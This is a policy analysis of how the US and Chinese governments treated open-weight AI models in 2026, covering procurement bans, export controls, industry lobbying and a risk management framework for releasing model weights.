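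Fraud is hard to attribute for a different reason. A bank may have a complete record of the payment and the messages that led to it, but a fluent message could have come from almost any recent model or from a person. Researchers can therefore learn little about the role of open weights from fraud statistics, even when the number of victims is well known.

Bans by closed developers are also an unreliable measure of how much harm the bans prevent. A banned user may give up, open another account under a false name or download an open model. If he downloads one, the closed developer can truthfully report that it stopped him, and no one may notice that he continued. Police and security companies could help show how often this happens by recording which models they find on seized computers and servers, and whether the user had been banned from a hosted service.

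## How governments treat open weights

In 2024, the US Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Two years later, most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using them. By early December 2026, the government had limited what federal agencies may buy and which chips Chinese developers may rent, but an American company could still download a Chinese model and build a product on it.

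### The dispute of July and August 2026

Commerce Department officials drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred light regulation blocked them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 and staff changes at the White House revived the idea. The options included putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for them. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, as do most accounts of what the White House wanted that summer.

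Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would discourage the use of Chinese models without formally banning them. He wrote that it could create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the large cloud companies stopped hosting the models, since start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts. Many banks and hospitals would presumably buy closed models instead, including OpenAI's. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national-security grounds.

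The industry letter in favour of open weights came out on 24 July. The copy that Microsoft published has more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories concede that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and distinguish ordinary distillation from theft.

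Among the letter's signers, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out machines with those chips, and DoorDash uses Chinese models in its operations. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. But the letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it because it wants the freedom to publish American weights and still want the government to keep Chinese ones out. OpenAI could gain from both, because it publishes gpt-oss and faces price pressure from Chinese models.

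Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The same test would be harder for open models to pass. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitor its customers more closely, while a developer that wants to publish weights has to retrain the model or withhold it. The difference would help Anthropic commercially, but that isn't a good reason to reject the proposal, because a mistaken release of weights is also harder to undo.

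Officials also took different approaches. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips and improperly extracting data from American models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted to support American open-source AI and said any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials told American AI companies that the government's new testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to people familiar with the meeting. The programme came from an executive order that President Trump signed in June, and it was voluntary. Chinese developers had no obligation to submit their models anyway, so the exemption gave up less than it might seem to. The government can also test an open model once its weights are public, as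 CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it can't use the result to stop the release.

The exemption could matter more for American developers, if it covers their open-weight models too. A closed developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary test when the government can order it to cut off customers, as it did to Anthropic in June. An exempt developer would avoid the delay of testing, which would give companies a small additional reason to publish their weights.

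### What Washington had done by December

The firmest measures apply to the government's own purchases. ZeroHedge's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a partisan account, reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department signed the order on 24 July, the date of the industry letter, but did not publish it until 19 October. The Pentagon already had a ban under the defence law for fiscal year 2026.

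The order's stated concerns include servers in China, the personal details people give at sign-up, and possible tracking of users. These concerns apply to DeepSeek's own app, but not to a copy of the weights running on an American server, which needs no DeepSeek account. Yet the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The government may have had another reason for this, such as hidden behaviour in the weights, but according to ZeroHedge the order doesn't set out the underlying evidence.

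It also names only one developer. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in September a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

Another purchasing rule favours openness. US federal guidance from December 2025 requires vendors to tell agencies how their language models are built, trained or modified, but exempts models acquired under free open-source licences (Ferraro, 2025, *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). On that wording, GLM-5.2, which has an MIT licence, has a better claim to the exemption than Kimi K3, whose licence requires some businesses to get a separate agreement. Exemptions like this one and those in the EU's AI Act give developers a reason to choose permissive licences, and they give disputes over the open-source label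 practical consequences.

In November, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the inquiry with the select committee on China, compares these models with Huawei's network equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and replacing it required a $5 billion programme.

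The comparison fits some companies better than others. A company that rents a Qwen model from an American host can change models fairly easily, and OpenRouter's customers often do. One that has fine-tuned a Chinese model and built it into several products may need months to replace it, as the committees warn. Even then, it would keep its copy and depend on Chinese developers only for the next model.

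The committees' most serious evidence concerns cyber attacks. They report that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Mythos Preview is a closed model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. But AISI reported a lag of four to seven months in July, and five months is within that range, so the lag may not have changed much. The more important change is that anyone can now download a model with a capability that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

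They also cite attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a DeepSeek model with an open-source Chinese program for testing network defences. This is more useful evidence than most reports of misuse because it identifies an open-weight model. But it doesn't show how much harder the attack would have been with another model, and other attackers have succeeded with closed models.

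*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the committees' account of the risks to companies "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering, precautions that make sense whoever trained the model. Uren is more worried that American developers will lose on price. The committees found that access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as access to Chinese ones, though they didn't work out what it costs companies to run Chinese models themselves.

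The committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the recommendations would extend the federal ban on DeepSeek to all Chinese models, apply it to work under federal contracts, and remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Most private companies could still use these models.

Three people told Reuters that administration officials had discussed a gentler measure for those companies, which would make firms such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models without imposing a new restriction. Airbnb replied that it runs "only a limited number of China-origin models", through American service providers that keep its data separate.

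Congress was also considering support for American open models. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to adopting these models, publish the risks of models from foreign adversaries, and compare the two groups on cost and performance. Evans introduced the bill on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). It passed a House subcommittee five days later, but would lapse if the outgoing Congress didn't pass it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect them to investigate AI companies and chip exports, though the Democrats' plans for AI legislation are unclear.

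Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Reuters reported in November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, though the DeepSeek order and Z.ai's place on the Entity List are exceptions. Foreign organisations on that Commerce Department list need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The listing did not stop Z.ai from publishing models or Americans from downloading them.

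### What a restriction can reach

The effects of these measures depend on where a government can intervene. It can tell its agencies what to buy, regulate companies that host models, and control who gets chips, but it can't recall a copy that someone has saved.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it would strengthen most |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting open weights from voluntary tests | Reported in August | Developers that publish weights |
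| Banning Chinese models from federal systems | In force for DeepSeek; House committees want to extend it | American developers, open and closed |
| Making hosts liable for Chinese models | Officials considered it in July | Closed developers, and clouds large enough to bear the risk |
| Making companies disclose Chinese models | Under discussion in November | American developers |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened | Closed American developers |
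| Restricting chips and remote access to them | Tightened in November | American developers, and Huawei within China |
| Promoting American open models | Bill passed a subcommittee | American publishers of weights, and companies that host them |

A rule for hosts would affect large models most. If American clouds stopped offering Kimi K3, most of their customers would lose it, because they lack the hardware to run it. A company or a criminal could keep using a small model such as Qwen3.8-27B on their own machine. The rule would remove the Chinese models that compete most directly with expensive closed ones, but it would barely affect the private use of small models, which governments find hardest to monitor. The rule would do more to prevent attacks that need a very large model, though an attacker could still rent machines abroad.

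After such a ban, American customers would need another open model. If Amazon's Ergo were the best one left, they would be nearly twice as far behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Ergo's licence also restricts resale by larger companies, so hosts might compete less freely on price. Amazon could gain from the ban almost as directly as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bans and disclosure rules also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor says it did most of the training itself. Most of the large American open models released in 2026 also build on Chinese ones. Evans' office says his bill would support models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available, but it is unclear whether an American derivative of Kimi would qualify. A broad definition of a Chinese model would exclude much of what American companies now offer as an alternative,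 while a narrow one would let companies avoid the rule with some fine-tuning.

Disclosure would at least provide some of the missing data on private use of open models. The rule would provide more if it covered every model a company relies on, including American ones, but it would then be less effective at embarrassing companies out of using Chinese models.

Governments can also address security without choosing between countries' models. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the Commerce Department assess advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of release and set testing practices for cloud providers that host models from untrusted developers. Hosts could then check a model for weaknesses before offering it, and customers would still have competing models to choose from. Smaller hosts might struggle to afford testing unless they could rely on a public assessment.

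### Export controls

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because Chinese developers need them for their next models.

US policy on chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, including 75,000 for Alibaba. By comparison, Moonshot can reportedly use about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, and these provide a substantial part of the computing capacity for its Kimi models. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped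 H200 shipments to China.

The government then moved to restrict rented chips. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that new rules from 16 November limit remote access to advanced American chips. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, on the Entity List. There were already signs that tighter control was having an effect. Z.ai had allegedly faced delays, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that data centres in the region had spare capacity.

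If Chinese developers publish later or less often, customers everywhere have fewer alternatives to closed American models. Chip controls could therefore raise the price of AI for American companies without restricting any model they use today. They also give Chinese developers a reason to help Huawei. ZeroHedge, citing The Information, reports that Huawei engineers have worked at DeepSeek's offices and used its suggestions in designing chips, and that DeepSeek aims to deploy more than 160,000 Huawei chips. The controls may protect the American lead for some years and then leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would have had without them.

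Export controls can also apply to American models. The June order required Anthropic to get a licence before making two models available to any foreign person. If the government imposed the same condition on open weights, it would effectively ban their publication, because anyone who downloads a model can pass it on. Chinese developers could continue publishing, so they would probably supply even more of the world's open models.

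Such a ban would also raise the question of whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. The other measures mostly avoid this question because they restrict purchases, hosting or hardware rather than publication.

Restrictions on closed models can also strengthen open ones. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but its disappearance gave foreign governments a reason to keep a downloaded model ready, even a weaker one. The best models for this purpose in mid-2026 were Chinese.

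### China's policy on releases

The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has issued a directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports that tie foreign users to Chinese technology. State investment funds and subsidised computing power help developers bear their losses. The committee selected this material to argue for restrictions, and the views of a few academics aren't necessarily government policy.

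China's public position is very different. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, describes China's approach as open and inclusive. It accuses Congress of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The accusation has some basis, since Evans' bill treats the two groups differently. But the editorial is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do if open releases stopped serving its interests.

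If the Chinese government wants foreign users to depend on Chinese models, permissively licensed weights are a weak tool. When an American hospital runs its own copy of GLM-5.2, nobody in Beijing can withdraw that copy, raise its price or read what the staff type into it. Kimi K3's stricter licence gives its developer more control, and Chinese companies would have still more over a future model that they offered only through their own services.

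The committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. This would have much the same effect on American customers as a US ban on new Chinese models. American developers of closed models would face less competition, and so would Chinese companies that kept access to the newest models at home.

### A framework for deciding what to publish

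The risk management framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is a middle course between banning open weights and leaving every release to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues limit it to open-weight models whose abilities in risky subjects approach or match those of frontier models. It would not cover a small translation model, for example, so most people who publish models would have nothing new to do.

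The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for warning signs that call for stronger measures. Developers judge how close a model is to these lines by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk.

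In an invented example, 1,000 people a year ask a model to help with a serious attack, and its developer will accept an average of one additional successful attack a year. If a hosted service stops 900 of them, the model can raise each remaining person's chance of success by one percentage point, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the developer publishes the weights and all 1,000 get help, the acceptable increase is a tenth of a point, so the limit is ten times as strict. But if the hosted safeguards stop only half of the people, the open model's limit needs to be only twice as strict as the hosted model's. To choose a sensible limit, a developer therefore needs to know how well closed models' safeguards work in practice.

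The framework doesn't cover the danger that AI escapes human control, because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely than a closed release does. Bostrom argues that openness can narrow a developer's lead and make it harder to pause for safety work, which suggests one way that publishing weights could increase the danger. His argument is theoretical, so it doesn't contradict their finding, but the leading developer would have reason to consider it.

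Developers that already have staff to test for biological and cyber risks would find the framework easiest to follow. A new company training its first frontier model would have to build such a team or pay outsiders. This could slightly favour established developers, though testing probably costs little compared with training.

Z.ai helped write the framework, and the House committees cite Z.ai's newest model as evidence of danger. If Z.ai published the tests it ran on that model and explained why it released the weights, outsiders could judge whether the framework changes developers' decisions.
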